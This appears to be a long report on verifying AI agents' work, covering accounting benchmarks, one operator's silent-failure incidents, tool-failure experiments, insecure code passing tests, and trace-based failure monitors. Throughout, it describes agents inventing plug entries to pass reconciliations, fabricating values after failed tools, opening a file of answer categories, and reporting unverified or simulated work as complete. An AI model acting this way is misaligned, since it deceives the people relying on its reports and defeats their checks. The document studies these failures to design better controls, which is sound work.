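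Lightbody's two balances show how a plug works. Suppose the ledger is $8,000 too high because the agent missed a $5,000 tax payment and a $3,000 supplier payment. Entering both payments brings the ledger down to $42,000, but so does a single invented entry of $8,000 for bank charges. The bank's record is independent of the agent, but the check uses only one number from it, and many combinations of entries produce that number. Matching every ledger entry to a line on the statement would expose the plug, because the bank shows no withdrawal of $8,000.

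A plug also makes the next month harder, because each month starts from the previous closing balance. The Penrose team saw a bank account's opening balance differ from the statement by more than $100,000. The models then either did nothing or made a first pass without removing duplicates, and the errors grew.

Other errors pass a bank reconciliation without a plug. Claude entered a web-hosting bill as a software subscription, even though the transaction history contained hosting bills in the correct account. Lee also reports that models tended to revert to recording expenses when cash moved, as in the earlier subscription error.

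AccountingBench covered one company, and Penrose has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models cannot do the job alone. The models it tested are also more than a year old.

### Accounting tests in 2026

Newer models still make serious accounting errors. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks at ten invented companies. Mercor, which builds AI tests, made the benchmark with Ramp, a finance software company. Experienced accountants wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, about 14 per task. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Models had eight attempts at each task. No model completed more than 21.5% of the tasks perfectly at least once, or more than 2.6% perfectly all eight times.

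Those figures understate how well agents would do everyday bookkeeping, because the team selected for tasks on which three earlier frontier models had scored poorly. The test dates from July 2026 and does not include the GPT-6 models. Its error analysis will probably stay relevant longer than its scores. In 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, no failure came from misusing a tool, and reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of failures, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5, for example, accepted a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted funds. Software modelled on Ramp's own, which validates the arguments of each tool call and blocks repeated calls, raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

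In one published run, two records agreed but were both wrong. Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a law firm had recorded costs it paid on behalf of clients. The firm's separate ledger for these advances and the matching account in its general ledger both showed a balance of zero. The model reported that the two reconciled and that the general ledger needed no adjustment. But the firm had recorded $23,500 in contract attorney fees as an expense when they belonged in that account, and both records were missing that amount. The model never opened the addendum on cost recovery that settled how to treat the fees.

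Software vendors report higher scores on shorter tasks. DualEntry, in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), found that the best model failed about one task in six. Chun, the company's chief financial officer, reported a test of older models in which the best was 79.2% accurate and GPT-4 was 39.8% accurate. Digits, another vendor, measured 81% for the best frontier model and 87% after adding skills and tools. In its 2025 test of sorting transactions into accounts, no general-purpose model had reached 70%, according to Public Accountant. If 87% of a company's transactions go into the right account, 130 of every 1,000 go into the wrong one, and the trial balance doesn't reveal the errors because it still balances.

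### A check the agent can see becomes a target

An agent that must pass a check before it can finish can either correct the error or change the data being checked. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefit and the harm of showing a model such a check. The models received invoices, bank statements and contracts, and had to produce journal entries and a balance sheet. If the documents contradicted each other, the correct response was to report the contradiction and produce no accounts.

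In one experiment, a program replayed the model's entries and compared the resulting balance sheet with the one the model had reported. It then showed the model where the two differed, for instance that current assets were $2,800 too low. It did not provide the correct answers, and the model could revise its work once.

This feedback raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points across three model families. Many of the original errors came from adding up the entries. DeepSeek Chat's balance sheets were right in about 7% of cases when it did the addition itself, and in 47% when software added up its entries. A company can avoid such errors by leaving the addition to software.

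The same feedback made smaller models worse at detecting contradictory documents, by 13 to 52 percentage points, though the experiment included only 23 contradictory sets, so the drops amount to 3 to 12 sets. This is probably because a message about a difference prompts the model to remove it, when it should stop if the documents contradict each other. The check also compares two things that the model wrote, so passing it shows that the work is consistent but not that it matches the documents.

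A sensible design would therefore use two checks. The agent sees the first and uses it to correct its work. The second runs afterwards, hidden from the agent, and compares individual entries with records the agent cannot create or change, such as bank statement lines and suppliers' invoices. The agent also needs an acceptable way to report that an account does not reconcile, because it has a reason to invent an entry if it can finish only by balancing the account. Neither Penrose nor Tumpati and colleagues tested this combination, but their results support each part of it.

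### What accountants add, and what it costs

Besides checking that the books balance, accountants separate duties. Different people make payments, record them and reconcile the accounts, so that someone working from other records can catch one person's mistake. The equivalent for an agent is to let it post entries but not edit bank data, create supporting documents or approve its own reconciliation. Accounting Today's *Ramp launches Stack for accounting firms* describes a product that partly does this. The agent prepares an entry and a workpaper linked to the source data, and nothing enters the client's ledger until a person authorises it. Because the agent wrote the workpaper, the approval adds an independent comparison only if that person opens the source data.

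Separating duties takes a second person's time and slows the close, and a business with one bookkeeper may have nobody else to share the duties. A participant in the frontpage discussion said the going rate in Vermont is $20 to $30 an hour for a bookkeeper and $200 for a good CPA.

A company could use another agent as the second reviewer, but its false alarms would add to the cost. For *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) created a year of records for each of 30 fictional Brazilian companies and planted two defects in each, one mechanical and one that required judgement. A program of fixed rules found the mechanical defect in 28 of the 30 companies but none of the defects that required judgement, because it had no rules for them. The best agent found 58% of each kind. Adding its findings to the program's cut the expected loss per company, in fines and wasted checking time, from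 about R$9,140 to R$5,070.

That saving is probably overstated, because the agents could open a file that listed the kinds of defect, and did so in most of the runs the researchers inspected. In a later trial with 60 companies and a stronger set of rules, an agent added 9 real findings and 123 false ones. The cheapest arrangement used the model only to transcribe scanned pages and left the checking to the rules. Theodoro and Theodoro call all these results exploratory, but the later trial is a reason to try better rules before paying for an agent that audits.

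A reviewer can find errors that totals don't reveal by drawing entries at random and comparing each with its invoice or contract. Checking the $1,200 subscription this way would show that it covers twelve months. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start with the documents and check that each one is recorded in the ledger. The agent should not choose the documents. Tumpati and colleagues found that 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents.

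The cost depends on how rare the errors are. If a share p of entries is wrong, a random sample of n entries contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of entries are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including an error, and raising that chance to 95% requires 149 entries. At five minutes per entry, checking 149 takes about 12 hours, which costs roughly $310 at $25 an hour or $2,480 at the CPA's rate. A sample of this size can show that an agent makes errors, but it is likely to miss any particular one. If one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the sample has a 1.5% chance of including it, so reviewers usually check the largest entries separately.

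External confirmation means asking a bank, customer or supplier directly what its records show. It can expose an invented sale, because the supposed customer has no record of it, or an unpaid bill that the agent never entered. It takes staff time and can delay the close, and some parties never reply. Outsiders also don't know how the company classifies its spending. The software supplier would confirm a payment of $1,200, but the January error would remain unless the company also asked which months the payment covered.

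## Tests and audits in daily operation: 22 silent incidents in one agent system

Accountants usually check an agent's entries once a month, but the engineers who run an agent have controls that work every day. A unit test runs a small piece of software on a prepared input and compares the result with an answer an engineer wrote in advance. A scheduled audit compares the live system with a list of rules, for example that every planned job appears in the computer's timetable. Both depend on somebody having thought of the right answer or rule beforehand. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents eight weeks of failures that got past thousands of such checks.

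### The system and its incidents

Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant that monitors new research papers, keeps about 1,100 notes and sends digests and answers over WhatsApp and Discord. It has run on a single Mac since March 2026 and has about 40 scheduled jobs. By June it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which are small programs that compare the system's code, settings and logs with 90 rules.

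Between 9 April and 2 June, the live system failed 22 times while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu sorts these incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the computer or operating system | 1 | A script relied on a Linux command that the Mac lacks, so it treated every tool as unavailable |
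| Wrong assumption about the live system | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Lost error message | 5 | An alert read only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", because three programs in a row had dropped the cause, an exhausted quota |
| Error turned into plausible text | 4 | A model wrote a report about a crisis that did not exist |
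| Skipped step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the timetable |

The 13-hour silence began when the agent, after handling an alert, wrote "task complete" notes in HEARTBEAT.md. The file looked like an ordinary place for notes, but the surrounding software reserves it. Any text in it makes the model answer with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needs attention, and another component deletes that acknowledgement from outgoing messages. For 13 hours the assistant answered every message from the user, but the system deleted the answers. The agent had permission to write to the file, and each component worked as designed. The system now intercepts the agent's attempts to write to the file.

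The incident that stayed silent for 60 days involved backups to an external drive. macOS was denying access to scheduled programs, including the tools meant to diagnose the problem. Those tools returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty result as normal.

The system is one person's assistant, not a company deployment. Wu built it with Claude, Anthropic's model, and also worked with Claude to classify the incidents and write the paper, without independent reviewers. A bigger limitation is that the incidents exclude failures the tests caught and failures nobody has noticed yet, so the counts cannot show how often agents fail or what share of failures tests catch. The detailed incident histories are more useful, because a company's agents also depend on schedules, logs and alerts.

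### From a malformed character to a platform crisis

Every night, one of the assistant's jobs searches about 290 notes for common themes. A language model extracts the main points from batches of notes, then a second model call combines them into a report. One night, a note contained half of a two-part character code, which is invalid on its own.

| Component | What it received | What it did |
|---|---|---|
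| Program that writes the request to the model | Text with the invalid character | Stopped with an error, leaving the request incomplete |
| Adapter that passes requests to the model | The incomplete request | Rejected it with "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" |
| Logging function | The error message | Printed it to standard output, the channel on which programs normally return results |
| Script that collects the results | Everything on standard output | Stored the error message as if it were the main points of the notes |
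| Model that writes the report | Error messages in place of main points | Found a theme in them and described a "Hugging Face platform crisis" |
| Delivery job | A finished report | Sent it to the user as a routine digest |

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. No such crisis had happened. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into output that is coherent and fitting but false.

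The error became data because one program printed it as a message and a script collected what the program printed. Both behaviors are normal on their own, so a unit test that compares one component's output with the expected output for the same input would have passed at every step. Catching the error required a comparison across steps, such as a check that the stored points came from the notes, or at least that they contained no error codes. The most important repair was a single redirection operator that sends diagnostic messages to a separate channel, so scripts no longer collect them as results.

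The same thing happened in a conversation. The system had stored an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model answered with invented instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. A stored alert looks like part of the conversation unless the software labels or removes it.

### How models respond to failed tools

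Controlled experiments have reproduced the central step, in which a model receives something unusable instead of data. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as account balances, and made every tool call fail. With a typical business prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool's reply had the status "error". When the status was "ok" but the reply contained "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. These included invented values, false excuses and answers that presented the unusable text as the value. Wu's stored error messages also had no failure status, because the script had filed them as results.

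Telling the model to start each answer with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% across all types of failure. Every call in the experiment failed, so it could not measure how often the instruction makes a model reject good data.

Agents on longer tasks are less reliable even when they see an error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents 2,100 times with injected faults. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate was 15% when the system denied permission and 38% when a tool returned only part of the data. In one run, an agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

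Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that used a second model and some fixed rules to compare the agent's answer with what its tools had returned. Wrong answers fell from 17% to 11% overall, but only from 38% to 32% when the data was partial. The $32,000 agrees with the rows that the agent received, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. The monitor would need another figure, such as the number of rows in the database.

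Agents may also ignore a warning. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents queried outside services for the number of items that matched certain conditions. When agents were warned that a count had failed a consistency check, they still reported it in 64% of runs. When the harness controlled how the failed result was handled, agents mostly said that they could not determine the count. But the harness cannot detect a wrong count that passes the consistency check.

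### Users as detectors

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of Wu's silent failures by noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as an ordinary user would, which kept finding more than the automated checks did. A reader can compare a digest with what they know about the world and what they expected to receive, which the tests could not do.

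The tests discovered almost none of the incidents, largely because of how the incidents were selected. Selection does not explain the user's 70% share in the same way, because monitoring or logs could have revealed those failures first. As Wu acknowledges, that share probably reflects an unusually good reader, since the user had built the system and knew what each digest should contain.

A company's customers know much less, and sometimes they have no reason to complain. If the shop's agent refunds the grinder instead of the cheaper kettle, the customer gains $22. A customer who notices may keep quiet, so the shop is more likely to hear about refunds that are too small than about those that are too large.

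At a larger scale, people still find many failures, though a smaller share than in Wu's case. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. False alarms made up 6.6% of their reports and 11.0% of those from automated monitors. The comparison covers generative AI services in general, nearly half of which were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones built for other services. Better monitors may have lowered the human share since then.

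Relying on users also means accepting the harm done before they notice an error. It works best when the company can still correct the result, for example when an agent drafts a report that staff will read before acting on it.

### Audits that prevent repeats but not new failures

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what the scheduled audit had contributed.

| Finding | Incidents out of 15 |
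|---|---|
| The checks already in place could have fully caught it | 0 |
| The checks already in place could have given a partial warning | 2 |
| The audit missed it because no check had ever considered that kind of problem | 12 |
| The checks added afterwards give at least half the protection needed against a repeat | 13 |

In an earlier failure, the audit passed while the service was down. Wu (2026) described it in an April blog post, when the system had 692 unit tests and 17 rules. Three scheduled jobs started without loading the system's settings, so they used a placeholder phone number and their WhatsApp notifications never arrived. Every test passed and the system complied with every rule. After three days, the user asked where the notifications were.

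Wu responded with programs that searched for missing rules. One found that 26 of the 31 registered jobs had no rule covering them. Another found 51 places where a script discarded the error message if a notification failed. Such searches can extend a known type of rule to everything on a list, but someone must first think of the type and have a list to search.

The number of governance checks grew from 36 in April to 827 in June. Wu reports that new forms of silent failure still appeared at a roughly constant rate, although whole incidents became less frequent towards the end. The system was also growing and its owner was looking harder for failures, so these figures don't measure how many incidents the extra checks prevented. However, they show that a large and growing set of passing checks is weak evidence that a changing system works.

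Preventing repeats is still valuable, because software repeats mistakes quickly. The owner once repaired a script that used a piece of code without loading it first, and two days later an automated tool put the same fault into eight other scripts. None of the faults that Wu had begun scanning the whole codebase for had returned by the end of the study, though some of the scans had existed for only a few weeks. The figure of 13 out of 15 is the operators' own assessment of their checks, not a count of repeats that the checks stopped.

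After the grinder refund, the shop could sensibly add a check that compares the product named in the customer's message with the product on the refunded order. This would probably catch the next refund of the wrong product, but not a refund for the right kettle sent to an expired card, unless someone had thought to check for that too.

### Checks that could not fail

At one point, 67 of Wu's governance checks did nothing. The program that ran them read each check's code from one field in a settings file, but the code for these 67 was in a field with a different name. The program therefore ran empty code, got no error, and recorded a pass. Wu writes that this went on for months.

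A check like this has a recall of zero and never raises a false alarm, so nobody has a reason to investigate it. It also adds to the number of passing checks a company can show its managers or customers. The operators found the fault when they deliberately broke what a new check was supposed to protect and the check still passed.

The standard remedy became what Wu calls sabotage validation. The operators deliberately introduce the fault a check should catch, confirm that the check reports it, and then undo the change. For example, a shop could test its refund check by entering a refund for the wrong order in a copy of its database. Testing each check this way takes time, and it shows only that the check catches the fault chosen for the test.

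The fault also has to be realistic. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a critical alert that was supposed to fire when no language model was available. It searched a log for a phrase that the monitored program never wrote. Its unit test passed only because the test supplied the phrase. Making the models unavailable in a test copy of the system would have exposed the problem.

Later audits found more checks that reported success when they had themselves failed. One check meant to verify the audit log returned "ok" even if someone had deleted the whole log. A scan for leaked passwords and keys reported "no leaks" both when it found none and when it could not run. A check therefore needs at least three possible results: passed, failed and could not run.

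### An automated reader of the output

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* also describes an attempt to automate the reading that had found most of the failures. Five fixed rules check for signs of past incidents, such as error codes inside a digest. If a rule matches, an LLM judge reads the text and must quote the passage it objects to. The software discards any quotation that does not appear in the text.

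In a test, the fixed rules caught all six examples of known failures and flagged none of four sound reports, but missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. The six successes are weak evidence of how the rules would handle future incidents, because Wu had written the rules from those failures. Also, 16 of the 24 incidents recorded by then had left no text for such a program to read. For example, a backup that stops running doesn't appear in a digest.

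The program then ran in full operation for 12 days and flagged nothing. Wu correctly declines to call this perfect precision, since precision is undefined without flags. The program flagged nothing in the following eight weeks either, although the owner found two defects in the nightly reports during August. The model had invented a credibility label for a source, and nearly all the citations in some reports came from a single month. The owner turned both into new rules.

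The first repair of the citation problem passed 22 new tests but only moved the concentration of citations from one end of the archive to the other. The tests checked the repaired mechanism but not which months appeared in the report. The second repair worked, and the system now checks the months directly.

The automated reader also had ten silent failures of its own. In one, its judge received only the first 2,000 characters of a sound report and marked it as truncated. For now, a program like this can take over the search for known faults, but a person still has to read for new ones.

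### Code that passes its tests and stays vulnerable

Companies also use tests to accept or reject code that agents write. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave seven agent frameworks 150 tasks that involved making insecure Python code safe. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, and together they produced 1,030 usable runs. In 252 of these, the code passed the available functional tests but a security scanner or a risk score flagged it. The researchers read these 252 cases and confirmed 170 as silent failures.

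In one task, a program built a system command from a user's input, so an attacker could insert their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, which produced the expected results. Across the 170 cases, agents left out a necessary protection in 82, added an inadequate one in 36 and introduced a new weakness in 52.

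Four of the frameworks divide the work among several agents, often including a reviewer, but the reviewers rarely flagged the weakness. In one task, the planning agent's plan did not restrict which files a user could open. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code because it had all the requested functions.

Changing the framework may not help much either. Bai and colleagues found that 107 of the 170 failures came from 26 tasks. On each of these tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness. Possible causes include the model, tasks and prompts that the frameworks shared.

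The 170 failures do not give a failure rate for current agents, because GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model and Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to find more examples of particular failures. The scanner and the risk score may also have missed weaknesses, so their recall is unknown. Of the 252 cases they flagged, 170 were real, a precision of about 67%. Both use a list of dangerous code patterns, which the functional tests lacked. A tester could also apply the method that exposed Wu's empty checks by giving the repaired program an input that contains an extra command. The test would fail because the program would run the command.

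## Reading the trace: 95 failed runs and the evidence nobody used

Tests and audits mostly check an agent's output or the system around it. A company can also read the stored trace of a run to see how the agent reached its output. Programmers have long debugged ordinary software from such records. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) applies the same idea to agents and divides the work into storing traces, finding failures and their causes, and using the diagnosis to make a repair.

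In production, a trace is often a tree of records called spans, one for each operation. A span has an identifier, a type such as "model call" or "tool call", a status, a start time, a duration and usually the input and output. The span for the grinder refund might show a tool call that took 400 milliseconds and had the status "OK", with order 1182 and $86 as input and a confirmation as output. A monitor is a program that reads these records during or after the run. It can raise an alarm that the run has failed, identify the step where it went wrong, or trigger a response such as another attempt or a handover to a person.

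Some faults are visible in a single span, for example as an error status or a tool call that took 15 seconds longer than usual. Others can be detected only by comparing the trace with something outside it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten types of fault into the tools and connections of five multi-agent applications and gave the traces to language models. The best model named the right type in only 24.8% of cases, and none found the faulty component in more than 31%. The models rarely recognised a bypassed guardrail, because the trace recorded only that the guardrail had let the request through. To recognise the bypass, a monitor also needs the policy under which the request should have been blocked.

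### Where the errors began

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the agents' own mistakes in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 88 of these runs, a team of agents had to research the answer to a question. An annotator read each trace in full and recorded where the error entered, whether anything in the trace contradicted it, who noticed, and what they did about it.

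Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and no people labelled a sample for comparison. The closest outside check is an older set of human labels, which mark the "decisive" step in each of the 88 research runs. Claude chose a step within one step of the human label in 52 of them. That is only mild support, because the shorter runs typically had about nine steps, and a random guess in a nine-step run lands within one step of the label roughly 30% of the time. In 37 runs Claude chose an earlier step than the human did, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on.

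The error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In the research runs, the failing output appeared a median of 5.5 steps later.

| Kind of first error | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabricated fact, result or tool argument | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handover between agents | 8 | 8% |
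| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 1% |

The grinder refund would count as a wrong decision, since the agent had both orders and the customer's message. In one of the fabrications, an agent passed the placeholder text "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool as if it were a real key, and the tool reported success.

A simple text search, which did not rely on Claude's judgement, found another problem in the full collection's 58 runs of one system, Magentic-One. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent that coordinates the others. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human labels blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these 25 failures, most often the one that browsed the web. An engineer who trusted the labels would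 have tried to improve the browsing agent instead of repairing the harness.

### Evidence that no agent acted on

In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained a message or an observation that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 32 runs, this evidence was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on it in 7 of the 68 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

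Wang and colleagues also describe a published trace in which a team of agents repaired a plotting library. One agent ran a test script that opened an interactive window, which needed a person to operate it. The agent still reported that the issue "has been resolved", and ended its report with "The above output is just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the results, declared the solution tested and finished the task.

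An experiment on faulty tools suggests why agents overlook such evidence. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on multi-step tasks and made one tool call go wrong in each faulty run. When the tool returned an explicit error, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well agents detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing had gone wrong. Telling them to check each result made no difference. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to error messages more than to the content of what a tool returns.

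The human-labelled runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* fit this explanation. With no visible error to prompt them, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84.1% of the failed software-engineering and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a monitor that checks only the end of a trace would find little evidence of the failure.

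### Why noticing the problem did not fix it

Something flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs. The agent that made the error, or its coordinator, raised the flag in 17 of these, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in 3. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, and only 4 removed part of it.

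In the typical case, a coordinating agent keeps a list of facts and a plan, and a false belief gets into one of them. The team acts on it and makes no progress. The coordinator then correctly records in its log that the run is going in circles, and chooses a different next step. But the false belief remains, so the new step fails too, and the team starts repeating itself in a different way.

The same could happen in the shop. Suppose the payment system rejects the grinder refund because the order is too old. The agent might try again, then offer store credit for the grinder, then ask a manager to approve an exception. These steps are different, but they all assume that the grinder is the broken item. To recover, the agent has to go back to the customer's message and drop that assumption.

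Sometimes nothing flags the loop. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the address of a code repository. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex to reply. A rule that hands the task to a person after, say, five identical turns would have ended the wait, but it would not have changed the account's name back.

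The finding that no response worked makes agents look worse at recovering than they are. All 95 runs had failed, so the sample excluded any run in which an agent repaired its error and then succeeded. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,259 desktop and web runs, including successful ones. Agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors in those runs without help, typically in two or three steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 66% of its errors on desktop tasks, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models may well do better.

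Fixing only some of the errors did little good, however. Agents completed the task in 60% of runs where they resolved every error, 18% where they resolved some, and 21% where they resolved none. Harder tasks may explain part of this difference. Errors also tend to lead to more errors. On the software-engineering tasks in *Locating Hidden Failures*, a step was wrong 40% of the time after a wrong step and 3% of the time after a correct one.

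Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of real recovery with a small calculation. Suppose that at each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without any recovery, about 5% of runs are still clean after 100 steps:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a run with an error also has a 25% chance per step of removing it, the share rises to nearly 60%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a monitor's alarm improves the outcome only if the response to it raises the chance of removing the error. Making a new plan based on the old belief doesn't raise that chance.

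### Which controls could have reached the error

For each run, Claude also listed the types of control that would have had the necessary information and could have acted on the faulty state. Several types could qualify for the same run.

| Control | What it compares | Runs reached | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | The agent's claims with evidence that the agent did not use | 70 | 74% |
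| Task contract | The plan and result with terms set at the start | 64 | 67% |
| Re-checking the environment | A belief with the current state of the outside system | 41 | 43% |
| Stop rule | The number of fruitless steps with a limit | 38 | 40% |
| Recorded sources | A stored fact with the place it came from | 36 | 38% |
| Human review | The proposed effects with the evidence given to a reviewer | 31 | 33% |
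| Fixed policy on tool calls | Each call with a set of rules | 30 | 32% |
| Tests | The result with a stated requirement | 20 | 21% |

A task contract records, before the agent starts, the outcome the agent should reach, what it must leave alone, its limits, and the evidence that will count as proof of completion. The terms stay the same even if the agent changes its plan. For the refund, the contract could allow the agent to refund only the one item the customer reported as cracked, and require the product name on the refunded order to match the customer's message. A person or program still has to write "kettle" into the contract correctly. In 10 of the 95 runs, the error arose at this step, because a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task.

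The judge's 74% is best read as an upper limit, because it measures how often the evidence was available to a judge, not how often a judge would have noticed it. The judges in the tau2-bench study also had the evidence, and closing language still misled them. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, the best of six frontier models found the first mistake in only 27% of failed software-engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any task with a control in place, so all the figures in the table are judgements about what could have happened.

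The ranking changes when the annotator picks only the most direct control for each run. Recorded sources come first with 20 runs, followed by task contracts and re-checking the environment with 17 each. The judge gets 11 and human review none. A rule against agents storing claims without a source would have blocked most of the fabrications, and enforcing it in software takes less work than having a judge reread a whole trace.

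Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. In the remaining 4, the error had spread to information shared with other agents. Restoring the shop's agent to the moment before the refund might help if it picked the grinder by chance, but if its instructions told it to refund the most recent order, it would refund the grinder again.

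A saved state also doesn't show that an error has occurred or how far back to go. There was only one run for which Claude listed saved states as a control that could both detect and reach the error. The figure of 35 is probably too optimistic for companies, because restoring an agent's state would not undo its effects on shared or outside systems, and the agents touched no such system in at least 92 of the 95 runs.

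### How much skill do failure monitors have?

Many researchers have built monitors that automatically detect failed runs or locate the error, and some report high accuracy. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared such monitors with rules that do not read the content of a run. The main detection test used 660 simulated customer-service runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Only 64 of those runs had succeeded.

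| What the monitor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.55 |
| An LLM judge's estimated chance of failure | 0.43 |
| The agent model's internal activations | 0.79 |

Counting steps beat both the text comparison and the judge, but it isn't a dependable signal. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in the airline domain but slightly shorter in retail, so a threshold that works for one service may be useless for another. The best monitor read the agent model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. After an adjustment for length, it could still partly distinguish failed runs from successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.68. However, a company that rents its model from a vendor generally can't access the activations.

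No monitor that read the runs located the error as well as a rule that always named the last step, which was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs. The rule scored well because of how the researchers had to define the right answer. They replayed each failed run and tested, after every step, whether the correct actions could still produce the required database. If a step made that impossible, as refunding the wrong order would, they labeled it the decisive step. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) contained such a step. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, for example by transferring the customer to a human. The researchers then by convention labeled the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. On failures with a verified decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than guessing.

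Some methods do have real skill. Naagarajan and Streif applied their correction to ten published results on the collection that supplied most of Wang and colleagues' runs, and six still beat the best content-free rule. One method found the labelled step in 52% of runs on a set where always naming the first step was right in 16%. *Locating Hidden Failures* describes Scout, a small model trained on human labels that located first mistakes better than the much larger frontier models. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each terminal task, the success rate rose from 82% to 90%. Choosing among attempts this way requires that they have no lasting effects, so it doesn't suit tasks such as issuing refunds.

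When failures are rare, even a monitor that detects most of them raises mostly false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector found 63% of failures when they allowed it to flag 10% of successful runs. At that setting, 25% of the flagged runs would be real failures if 5% of all runs fail, and only 6% would be if 1% fail. They therefore recommend using the detector to rank runs for human review.

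### Exact checks and a second attempt

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports better results from replacing statistics with arithmetic. One check recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the agent's tool results. A second confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. A third tests whether each tool result has a form the tool can return.

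On the same runs, the check on totals caught 60% of failures and a statistical monitor caught 54%. The monitor also flagged 11 of 63 correct runs, whereas the check flagged none. Adding the check on required calls raised the share of failures caught to 96%. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures in those runs, so a later test on 120 new runs is fairer. In that test, the check on totals caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, again without a false alarm in 64 correct runs. But checks that wrongly flag about 4.6% of correct runs would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 64. With that false-alarm rate, if 1% of runs failed, only about 17% of alarms would point to real failures. A company would need a much longer record of correct runs to rule out a false-alarm rate that high.

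Dubey also tested whether detecting an error could help the agent correct it. The software returned each flagged run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, then let the agent continue. Retrying with no further information repaired 16% of the wrong runs. Telling the agent which check had failed raised this to 45%. Across all 120 runs in that experiment, the share of successful tasks rose from 52% to 73%, and the procedure did not make any correct run wrong. Agents that also received the recalculated values did no better, at 36%, so the improvement did not come from giving them the answer.

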